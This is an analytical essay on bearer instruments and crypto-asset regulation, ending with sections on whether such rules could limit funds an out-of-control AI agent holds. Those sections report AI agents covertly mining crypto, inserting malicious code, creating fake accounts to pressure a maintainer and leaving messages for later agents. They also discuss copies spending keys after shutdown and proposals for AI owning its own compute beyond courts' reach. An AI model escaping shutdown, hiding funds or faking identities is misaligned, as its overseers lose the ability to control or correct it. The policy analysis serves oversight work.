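Many people leave their coins with an exchange instead. The exchange keeps the keys, normally knows who its customers are and can refuse a withdrawal. It therefore makes a bitcoin traceable and freezable, as a depository did for the bearer bonds in its vault. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) notes that an exchange usually records payments between its customers only in its own books. The public cannot see these payments, but the police can ask the exchange who made them.

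### The same theft in five forms

If a burglar steals $10,000 in banknotes, the owner can do little, even with a list of the serial numbers. Had the money been on prepaid cards, the owner could call the issuer, which can cancel them because it must approve each purchase.

If a burglar copies the private key to $10,000 of stablecoins and sends the coins to a new address, the owner can see that address on the public ledger. The issuer can usually block the address without knowing who the burglar is, and the coin's software will then reject any payment from it. But the burglar may need only a few minutes to swap the coins for another asset.

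The owner of stolen bitcoin can watch the coins move from address to address but cannot stop them. The owner's best hope is that the thief sends them to an exchange that checks its customers' identities. The thief can make the coins harder to trace by using a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins and pays them out to new addresses.

An owner of Monero cannot reliably trace the coins. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, each payment mixes the coins being spent with 15 decoys, so an outsider sees 16 candidates. Someone tracing a payment back through three such steps could face 4,096 possible paths (16 × 16 × 16). Other clues, such as an exchange's withdrawal records, may rule out some of them. Monero's developers are preparing an upgrade that would make tracing even harder.

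### Are crypto-assets "digital bearer instruments"?

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, called stablecoins bearer instruments in *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025), a chapter of its annual report. Its argument starts with an ordinary bank payment, in which the sender's bank reduces one balance, the recipient's bank increases another, and the central bank moves money between the two banks. The recipient gets nothing until her bank updates her account, so she needs a bank that knows who she is.

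A stablecoin moves straight from one address to another, and the recipient gets a claim on an issuer that may never have heard of her. The town that borrowed in 1980 might not have known its creditors either. The chapter compares stablecoins with the notes that private American banks issued in the nineteenth century.

Stablecoins change hands like bearer securities, but they differ in how they are recorded and blocked. A bearer bond that had passed through ten owners carried no trace of the first nine, whereas a stablecoin leaves a public trail of addresses. A paying agent had to wait for someone to present a stolen bond, but a stablecoin issuer can freeze a stolen coin while it is still in the thief's wallet. The software will then reject any payment from the blocked address, even if its owner acted in good faith.

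The chapter acknowledges that investigators can trace stablecoins and that issuers have occasionally frozen them, but argues that this works for high-profile cases, such as a ransomware attack on a prominent target, and probably not for billions of everyday payments. That is a good reason not to rely on investigators to keep illicit money out of a payment system, but a weaker reason to call stablecoins bearer instruments, because nobody could have traced paper bonds this way even in a high-profile case.

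The owner of a burnt bearer bond could ask for a replacement, but the Bank for International Settlements notes that someone who loses the private key to a crypto-asset cannot get the money back.

An issuer could also make a stablecoin much more like a registered bond. The chapter suggests blocking every address by default and unblocking it only after someone has checked the owner's identity. FATF describes a Swiss plan to do this with a franc stablecoin. Banks and exchanges would verify who owns each self-held wallet before adding it to an approved list, and only listed wallets could send or receive the coins. FATF warns that such a list may drive away people who want privacy. Most issuers instead let everyone use the coin and block particular addresses, often at the request of police.

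The bearer label does not suit bitcoin, because a bearer bond is a claim on its issuer and a bitcoin is not a claim on anyone. The Bank for International Settlements applies the label to stablecoins and treats bitcoin as a speculative asset. The difference matters for policy because bitcoin has no issuer to pay a tax like the one TEFRA imposed on issuers of bearer bonds.

Like bitcoin, Monero has no issuer, but its ledger hides the transaction history that bitcoin's ledger makes public. Monero is therefore closer than bitcoin to a banknote that people can send over the internet.

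### European rules on "anonymous instruments"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from 10 July 2027, covers old and new forms of anonymity in one short chapter on "anonymous instruments". Article 79 deals with accounts, privacy coins, prepaid cards and bearer shares, and Article 80 with cash.

| Instrument | Rule | Who must obey | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
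| Anonymous bank, payment and crypto-asset accounts, passbooks and safe-deposit boxes | They may not keep them | Banks, other financial institutions and crypto-asset service providers | None |
| Privacy coins | They may not keep accounts that allow customers to hide transactions with them | The same firms | None |
| Anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU | They may not accept payments from them | Financial firms that process card payments for shops | Cards that EU technical standards allow because of a proven low risk |
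| Bearer shares | They may not issue them, and must convert, immobilise or deposit old ones | Companies | Companies with securities listed on a regulated market; shares that exist only as book entries or that a depository has immobilised |
| Bearer share warrants | They may not issue them | Companies | Warrants held through intermediaries |
| Cash payments above €10,000 | They may not make or accept them | People trading in goods or providing services | Payments between private individuals; payments and deposits at the premises of banks and similar firms |

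Owners of existing anonymous accounts, passbooks and safe-deposit boxes keep them but must pass identity checks before using them in any way. The regulation also bans any account that allows "increased obfuscation of transactions", including through anonymity-enhancing coins. An exchange that knew every customer's name would still break this rule if it let customers use Monero to hide their payments.

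For bearer shares, the article follows the sequence that individual countries had used before. Companies have until 10 July 2029 to convert the old shares into registered form, immobilise them or deposit them with a financial institution. After that, any remaining bearer shares automatically lose their voting and dividend rights until they are converted, immobilised or deposited. Any still outstanding on 10 July 2030 must be cancelled, which reduces the company's share capital by the same amount. The article does not compensate the former owner, so someone like Maria, who was too ill to act, would have to seek a remedy under national law.

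The cash limit also applies to payments that appear to be linked, so a car dealer cannot take €15,000 in two instalments. Member states can set a lower limit, and those that already had one keep it. Banks must report cash payments and deposits of more than €10,000 made at their premises to the national agency that analyses suspicious transactions.

The chapter groups these instruments together because none of them names the holder, but the remedies depend on whom a legislature can command. It can order a company that issued bearer shares to stop recognising their holders. Monero has no issuer, so legislatures instead bar exchanges and banks from handling it.

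Private holding therefore remains lawful. Someone in Lyon can keep Monero in her own wallet and pay a friend with it, just as she can give the friend €20,000 in banknotes. Article 80 does not mention crypto-assets, so it would not stop the car dealer from accepting €15,000 in Monero. The dealer would find it harder to exchange the coins for euros, because exchanges in the EU could not keep the kind of account needed.

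### The American duty to block stablecoins

The United States has concentrated on stablecoins, where it can regulate an issuer. The Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act (GENIUS Act), which became law in 2025, allows a company to issue stablecoins only if it has the technology to obey any "lawful order" and will do so (official text reproduced in RegAlert, 2026).

The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its main rule in October 2026. That rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption, but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

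FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed the detailed blocking rules in April. The public could comment until 9 June, according to Business Law Today's *From Money Transmitters to PPSIs* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026, so the details could still change.

Under the proposal, an issuer must be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. It must also obey orders to seize, freeze or destroy ("burn") coins. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* stresses that these duties cover the secondary market, where coins pass between people who may never have dealt with the issuer. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the agencies expect the general duty to block transactions to matter mainly for sanctions.

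An order has to identify the coins or the wallet with "reasonable particularity", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026). If a court orders an issuer to freeze the coins at a particular address, the issuer must comply even when nobody knows whose address it is. An order that named a suspect but gave no address might not be specific enough.

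In June, FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers check the identity of only those customers who deal with them directly. The agencies considered a duty to identify every holder unfeasible, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. The law firm Sidley points out that they also did not propose that issuers monitor the secondary market or report suspicious payments there.

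If these proposals become final, an American stablecoin will be freezable wherever it goes, but often not traceable to a person. FATF's rule on bearer shares did more to reveal the owner. The American approach avoids collecting the names of millions of ordinary users, but it works only if somebody first discovers the right address, and the issuer has no duty to look for it. FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect more identifying information on cross-border payments and to extend the requirement to crypto-assets, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

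Freezing also has technical limits. A holder can lock a stablecoin in a program on one blockchain and receive a substitute, called a wrapped coin, on another. The stablecoin's issuer cannot directly freeze one person's wrapped coins. It can freeze the locked coins that back the wrapped coins, but this would hurt everyone who holds wrapped coins.

Some issuers may not want the power to freeze their coins. FATF's July update on crypto-assets (2026) describes the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate that had laundered at least $4 billion. After another company froze more than $29 million of its stablecoins in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. FATF concludes that the freeze led directly to the new coin, which is plausible given the order of events, though this is only one case. Customers had to trust Huione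 to redeem the coins, and authorities could still pursue the company and any reserves they could find.

### FATF and self-held wallets

FATF requires countries to regulate exchanges and stablecoin issuers much as they regulate banks. Under its "travel rule", an exchange must collect the names of the sender and the recipient, even when its customer is paying someone who holds their own keys. But if two people pay each other from self-held wallets, which FATF calls unhosted wallets, no regulated firm takes part, so nobody has to check their identities or report a suspicious payment.

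FATF said in March 2026 that its standards do not explicitly apply to such wallets or to payments between them. Its July update called the lack of anyone to report suspicious payments a "structural gap". It has not asked countries to close the gap by prohibiting self-held wallets, as it asked them to prohibit new bearer shares in 2022. Countries should instead assess the risk and reduce it, mostly through the firms they can regulate. FATF lists several measures that countries and firms have tried:

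- exchanges limit how much a customer can send to a self-held wallet;
- exchanges check who owns the wallet before sending anything to it;
- regulators refuse licences to platforms that allow such transfers.

It also recommends that countries consider requiring stablecoin issuers to keep the power to freeze and burn coins. None of this guidance is binding.

In FATF's 2026 survey, 66 jurisdictions rated the risk of payments between self-held wallets: 58 rated it high, five medium and three low. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collected and assessed figures on these payments, so at least 27 of the 58 apparently reached their rating without such figures. Better data may not have been available. When FATF tried to measure the payments itself, different companies' estimates disagreed too much to give a definite answer.

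Weak enforcement also limits the travel rule's effect. In the same survey, 83 per cent of respondents had passed legislation to adopt it, but almost half of those had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action.

### What happened when exchanges dropped Monero

Monero is an early test of what happens when intermediaries refuse an asset that has no issuer. Binance, Kraken, OKX and other large exchanges have delisted it or restricted its trading, citing regulation and the difficulty of tracing it, according to CryptoRank's *TRM Labs reports elevated XMR activity despite exchange delistings*. Dubai has banned it.

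People kept using Monero. *Monero in 2025*, a report by TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, found that the number of transactions was stable and still above its pre-2022 level. In early 2026 the price rose 60 per cent in four days to a record high. It then fell back, but ForkLog put the gain over the year at 51 per cent, more than bitcoin's.

Monero became more popular with some criminals. Oramas (2026), in *Monero Usage Holds Firm Despite Exchange Delistings, TRM Labs Finds*, reports that 48 per cent of the darknet markets (hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods) that opened in 2025 accepted only Monero. This figure counts new markets rather than sales, so a few large markets that also take bitcoin could still handle most of the trade.

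Ransomware victims, by contrast, still pay most ransoms in bitcoin, although gangs often ask for Monero and may offer a discount for using it. TRM Labs attributes this to the tension between privacy and ease of use. A hospital that needs to pay by tomorrow can buy bitcoin quickly from a large exchange but may struggle to find enough Monero. The delistings may therefore have made Monero less useful for large payments by people who do not already own it.

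These figures rule out a collapse like the one in bearer bonds after 1982 or in Panamanian bearer shares before 2015. They don't show what would have happened if the exchanges had kept Monero, and use might have grown much faster. The price is a poor measure of use because speculators can push it up. The ledger also hides the amounts, so a stable number of transactions could conceal a large rise or fall in the money changing hands.

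One likely reason is that companies with bearer shares depended on banks, while a Monero user only needs somebody who will accept the coins. *Moneros Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025) found that regulation and the loss of exchanges had pushed users towards platforms where people trade directly. ForkLog also reports that trading moved to decentralised platforms after the delistings.

These platforms do not always protect their users' privacy. The 2025 study of one platform, Haveno, found a weakness that let outsiders identify Monero transactions connected with it. In some cases they could also find the other half of the trade on a public ledger such as bitcoin's. Leaving the large exchanges may therefore have exposed some traders to a new kind of tracing.

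It also took them further from supervisors. FATF wants countries to regulate decentralised platforms if somebody controls them, but 132 of the 142 jurisdictions in its survey had not identified any such platform on their territory. Only two had licensed or registered one.

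## Could similar rules shrink what an AI agent can hold beyond reach?

A company that runs an AI agent can normally stop it by shutting down the server, cancelling the agent's passwords and closing its accounts. But the private key to a self-held crypto-asset works for anyone who has a copy. If another copy of the agent, or a person or program that works with it, has the key, they can keep spending the coins on computing and other services after the company has switched off the original agent.

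A key is harder to seize than a bearer certificate because it can be copied. Police who take a certificate stop everyone else from using it, but police who find a key have to move the coins to an address they control before someone with another copy spends them.

### Agents with wallets

AI agents can already trade crypto-assets and move money through a service that the exchange Coinbase launched in June 2026, according to *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026). Most agents seem to pay with a coin that its issuer can freeze. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) puts the share of agents' payments made in the dollar stablecoin USDC at 98.8 per cent. This is reassuring about ordinary agents, but the figure covers payments rather than savings, and an agent that had escaped its operator's control might hold something else.

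Agents may not need money of their own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls the assumption that they do the first mistake in thinking about agents as corporate spenders. If an agent spends from its employer's account within set limits, the employer can leave it with nothing by withdrawing permission. That is probably the best arrangement for a company that wants to stay in control, but it doesn't cover money an agent obtains by itself.

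Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that such access creates new kinds of harm. They begin with three incidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into handing over $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine crypto-assets. The first two agents lost money. Only the Alibaba agent was acquiring resources, and none of the three went on spending after its operator had shut it down.

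The paper is mainly about what could happen next. In its example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically and that usually even its author cannot change. Switching off the agent would not stop the program from collecting money. Because blockchain addresses carry no names, investigators might not find out which agent wrote the program, or even that an agent wrote it. A company selling computing power might also supply the agent without knowing that its customer was an AI.

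Marino and Juels would therefore treat the ability to use crypto-assets as a dangerous capability in itself, one that suggests an AI system could do great harm. They point out that tests of whether a model can copy itself already check whether it can set up a bitcoin wallet. They accept that a critic might see this as familiar crypto crime committed by AI agents instead of people, but reply that agents can act in much larger numbers than people, make different mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them.

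### An invented portfolio

Suppose a small company gives an agent $10,000 to invest, and the agent spreads it over five assets. The company then discovers that the agent has been defrauding people. It switches the agent off but suspects that a copy is running on someone else's computers.

| Holding | Amount | Who can block it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Account at a regulated exchange | $3,000 | The exchange |
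| Stablecoins in a self-held wallet | $2,500 | The issuer, once somebody finds the address |
| Self-held bitcoin | $2,000 | Nobody |
| Self-held privacy coins | $1,500 | Nobody |
| Prepaid credit with a computing company | $1,000 | The computing company |

The exchange account and the prepaid credit are in the company's name, so two telephone calls may be enough to block that $4,000. The other $6,000 is in stablecoins at an address the company does not know, so the older rules on bearer securities would have to cover it.

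### Penalising the issuer

TEFRA's main penalty for companies, the loss of the tax deduction for interest, would not hurt a stablecoin issuer, because the GENIUS Act forbids issuers to pay interest to holders. Congress could instead charge a yearly tax on coins at addresses whose owners the issuer has not identified.

Suppose an issuer has $10 billion of coins at such addresses and earns 4 per cent a year, or $400 million, on the money behind them. A tax of 1 per cent on the coins, the rate in TEFRA, would take $100 million, and the issuer might pay it. A tax of 4 per cent would take all $400 million, and the issuer would do better to identify the holders and block the addresses of those who refused. That would block the agent's $2,500 without anyone having to look for it.

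Bitcoin has no issuer to tax. A government could tax miners, the companies that maintain its ledger, but others would take their place. When China banned mining in 2021, the network kept running on machines elsewhere. A penalty on stablecoins alone might lead agents to hold more bitcoin.

Roberts's reply about gold applies here to some extent, since the substitute is less convenient than the original. An agent with a computing bill to pay next month can rely on $2,500 of stablecoins to cover it, but if it holds $2,500 of bitcoin instead and the price falls by a fifth, it has only $2,000. A human saver might find that risk unacceptable. It is unclear whether an agent would, and it would still have most of the money after losing $500.

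### Banning new issues

A government can forbid companies to sell anonymous prepaid cards, or stablecoins that nobody can freeze, just as FATF had countries forbid new bearer shares. Such a ban would not immediately affect the cards or stablecoins an agent already holds.

The later effect of a ban on new issues depends on how long the old assets last. Prepaid credit disappears as people spend it, so a ban on new anonymous cards could remove them from circulation within a few years. Stablecoins can circulate until someone redeems them. Like a share, a bitcoin never matures, and about 95 per cent of the 21 million coins that the software will ever create already exist. Even if every miner obeyed a ban, it would affect only the remaining 5 per cent.

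Programmers can also create a new crypto-asset without setting up a company, so there may be no one the ban applies to. But an unknown coin buys very little until exchanges list it and sellers accept it, and governments can regulate many of those firms. A ban on new assets would therefore depend heavily on stopping regulated businesses from handling them.

### Setting a deadline

A stablecoin issuer could enforce a deadline much as companies with bearer shares did. The law might give holders 18 months to attach a name to each address, then require the issuer to block any address without one.

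This would solve a problem with freezing orders, which have to identify the coins or the wallet. In the example, the issuer would block the agent's $2,500 on the deadline even if nobody learned that the wallet belonged to an agent. The copy could keep the money only by registering, which would require a convincing identity.

A deadline would also catch people who had done nothing wrong, such as those too ill to register or without identity papers. An issuer could treat them better than Britain treated bearer-share owners who missed its deadline. It could keep holding the dollars behind a blocked coin and pay the owner whenever she proves who she is, so a legislature would not need to cancel the coins.

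With bitcoin, no company can withhold anything, so the people who run the network would have to adopt software that rejected unregistered coins. This is technically possible, but few would want to do it. Marino and Juels note that users of Ethereum, another large blockchain, have undone past transactions at least once, but permanently enforcing a government's register would be a much bigger commitment.

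### Shutting the assets out of regulated firms

Legislatures can still forbid exchanges, banks and shops to handle an asset, as the EU has done with privacy coins on exchanges. A rule for agents might let regulated firms accept crypto-assets only from registered wallets. It would not freeze any of the $6,000 while the money stayed where it was, but it would make all of it harder to spend.

If companies that rent out computing had to identify their customers and refuse unregistered coins, an AI agent could keep its money but have trouble paying to run copies of itself. The largest AI models need specialised chips, most of which are in data centres. Monero is the obvious objection, because it survived being dropped by the large exchanges. But people who use it to buy drugs only need a dealer who accepts it, and drug dealers are harder to regulate than the companies that rent out these chips.

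This is the most promising reply to the objection, but smaller models run on ordinary computers, sellers in other countries may ignore the rule, and an agent might want to pay for something else, such as a person's help. The rule may therefore reduce what the agent can buy without stopping it from buying. If the agent has to give up a fifth of the coins' value to find a willing seller, its $6,000 buys $4,800 of computing.

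Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan already block agents that can pay in stablecoins, and asks whether identity checks could change that. The companies' policy is broader than a rule on unregistered assets would be, because it also keeps out agents whose owners are respectable.

### Naming a responsible person

The law does not recognise an AI agent as an owner, so a register of agents' holdings would need the name of the person or company responsible for each agent.

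Several American states have gone some way towards this by declaring that AI systems cannot be legal persons, which means they cannot have legal rights or duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had passed theirs by 2024. Tennessee's governor signed a fourth in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill that March by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). These laws have changed little so far because AI systems already had no rights, and they mostly stop judges from granting any.

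The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent AI systems from owning or controlling any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system would legally belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that he wants courts to be able to conclude that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

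Under this bill, the missing $6,000 would belong to the company. A victim of the fraud could sue the company for it, and the company could not defend itself by claiming the money was the agent's. Failing to supervise an AI system may also count as negligence under the bill. Both rules give a business good reason to keep control of its agent's keys. But the bill does not require anyone to list an agent's addresses, and it cannot block a payment, so the copy could still spend the money without legally owning it.

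The bill's wording would also cause problems. One firm may build the model, a second may turn it into an agent and a third may run it, and the bill does not specify which of them owns the bitcoin. Read literally, it would also transfer clients' savings to a fund manager who used AI to manage them. The drafters could have ruled out that result in the text, though a court would probably avoid it anyway.

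The Ohio bill's rules on companies are better. An agent that cannot own property might still run a company that can, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws already in force do not address this. The bill would bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers. It would also let victims pursue a parent company that had deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages, or had used a chain of companies to hide who was responsible.

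The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The legislature's page on its progress, *House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives), lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. A year later, that committee had eight AI bills waiting, according to Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected none to pass before the two-year session ends. Any bill still waiting then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

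### Identifiers and false names

A more practical way to attach a name is an agent identifier, a credential that links an agent to whoever is responsible for it. An exchange or shop would check it before dealing with the agent and could refuse all the agent's payments once the responsible person reported that the agent was out of control. AI Frontiers has also published a call for such a standard, called Agent ID.

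Identifiers would work well for agents whose owners want Amazon to accept them. But an agent without one looks like any other anonymous customer. Marino and Juels stress how hard it is to tell from a blockchain whether a person or an agent made a payment. A shop that wants to exclude unidentified agents may therefore have to ask its human customers to identify themselves too.

The name may also be false. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a test, had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and had created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, the maintainer refused the code. The test was a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17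 of them by Mythos 5. One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the results are weak evidence of how often a publicly available model would behave this way. The institute found no lasting harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also invented identities in simulations the following month.

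These incidents suggest that a register would fail if it accepted whatever name an agent typed in. They are not evidence that an agent could pass a bank's identity check, which is much harder than opening an account on a software site. The reused accounts are at least as worrying, because a credential that one agent obtains honestly might end up with another. An agent could also find a real person willing to lend a name, as owners of shell companies have long done.

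A named person would be much more useful if they held a second key. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need a human signature as well as the agent's. If the company in the example had kept one of two required keys, it could have stopped every copy of the agent from spending anything by refusing to sign. This works even for bitcoin and privacy coins, and it prevents secret transfers much as immobilising bearer shares did.

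The company has to set up the wallet this way before the agent receives any money. An agent that creates a wallet by itself will not give anyone a second key. The human may also approve payments without reading them, or the agent may give a misleading reason for a payment. Marino and Juels want researchers to study both problems.

### What happens to the $6,000

| Rule | Becomes freezable | Only becomes harder to spend | Untouched |
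|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on issuers | $2,500, if the issuer blocks unregistered addresses | – | $3,500 |
| Ban on new issues | – | – | $6,000 |
| Registration deadline | $2,500 | – | $3,500 |
| Exclusion from regulated firms | – | $6,000 | – |
| Named person | $2,500, if that person knows the address | – | $3,500 |
| Named person with a second key | $6,000 | – | – |

A government could combine a registration deadline with exclusion from regulated firms. The issuer would then block the copy's stablecoins, and the remaining $3,500 would buy $2,800 of computing at the discount assumed earlier. If a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, the copy could run for about 58 days. With neither rule, its full $6,000 would last 125 days.

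Those figures assume that the copy earns nothing. If it costs $2 an hour to run, it needs only $48 a day to keep going indefinitely, and a capable agent might earn that. Rules about holdings would then matter less than whether customers could pay it in a form that nobody can block. Exclusion from regulated firms would also help limit such payments, because an honest business that hired the agent would find it awkward to pay in unregistered coins.

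### What it would cost everyone else

Most self-held crypto wallets belong to people, not AI agents. If agents owned one such wallet in a thousand, a rule requiring every wallet to be registered would collect the names of 999 people for every agent, and the agents it was meant to find would be the least likely to register honestly.

Some of those 999 would have good reasons to object. They may not trust an exchange to stay solvent, or may live under a government that freezes the accounts of its critics. A register of names and addresses would also reveal more than the old registers of bondholders, and would be useful to thieves, because anyone who got hold of it could look up each address on the public ledger and see what its owner had paid and received since opening it.

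In the United States, the political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on digital assets made it federal policy to protect people's ability to hold those assets themselves. His administration's agencies have also rejected identifying every stablecoin holder. The administration is therefore unlikely to ask Congress for a register of every wallet.

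Marino and Juels think controls should apply only to agents, partly because crypto users would not accept anything broader. The duty would fall on the people who deploy agents. A company might have to report its agents' wallets and keep a second key to each, while a private person with a bitcoin wallet would have no new duty. This is much less intrusive than broader controls, and it would cover the $10,000 in the example because the company gave the agent that money. It would not cover money an agent obtained without its operator's knowledge, which is the case that worries people most.

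The narrower rule still seems the better place to start. Companies that deploy agents have names and addresses, and they could add a second key with little trouble. A universal register would heavily burden millions of people, and an agent could still escape it by using a false name or a private supplier.

### Would agents be safer if they could own property?

Some scholars think that barring AI systems from owning property would make them more dangerous. AI Frontiers summarises the work of Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced AI systems could usefully own property and make contracts, so that the law could hold them accountable. An agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so it would have a reason to obey the law if a court could take these away. This would work even if the agent were not conscious, as it does with companies.

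Suppose an agent can gain $3,000 by cheating a customer and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. If it owns $10,000 and a court can take all of it, cheating costs the agent $5,000 on average, which is more than it gains. If the agent owns nothing, the court can punish only the operator.

If the agent owns the same $10,000 but a court can reach only the $4,000 in the exchange account and prepaid credit, the expected penalty falls to $2,000 and cheating becomes profitable. Property therefore makes an agent accountable only if someone can take it away. Salib and Goldstein's argument is compatible with registration, but it conflicts with Ohio's bill, which would forbid an agent to own anything.

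Agents might not respond to fines. A copy with its own money might not care what happened to the original's money. AI Frontiers also concedes that agents could use property rights to build up wealth and power at people's expense, though it adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might do this without any rights. It calls the overall effect on behaviour unclear and suggests small trials. It also favours narrow bans, such as on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, over laws that rule out legal status altogether. But a ban on bank accounts could backfire, because they are among the easiest assets to freeze.

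Rights could also slow down a freeze. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the related fear that rights would make it unlawful to switch off a dangerous system. It answers that courts regularly settle conflicts between people's rights and could do the same here. It accepts that switching off a system without rights may take less paperwork, but argues that such a system may also be less willing to cooperate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI system can go offline for a while without permanent harm, so safety and rights may seldom conflict.

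The same reasoning applies to a frozen account, because the owner gets the money back if the court rules in its favour. The order of events matters more, because if a court had to hear the agent before freezing its stablecoins, the agent could move them within minutes. A workable rule would let the issuer freeze the coins first and give the agent, or the person responsible for it, a prompt hearing afterwards.

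Not every proposal leaves room for such rules. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the computing it needs to exist, and that these rights should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. In the example, the computing company can cancel the agent's $1,000 of prepaid credit today. If that credit paid for the computing that kept the copy running, this proposal could put it beyond the reach of any court.
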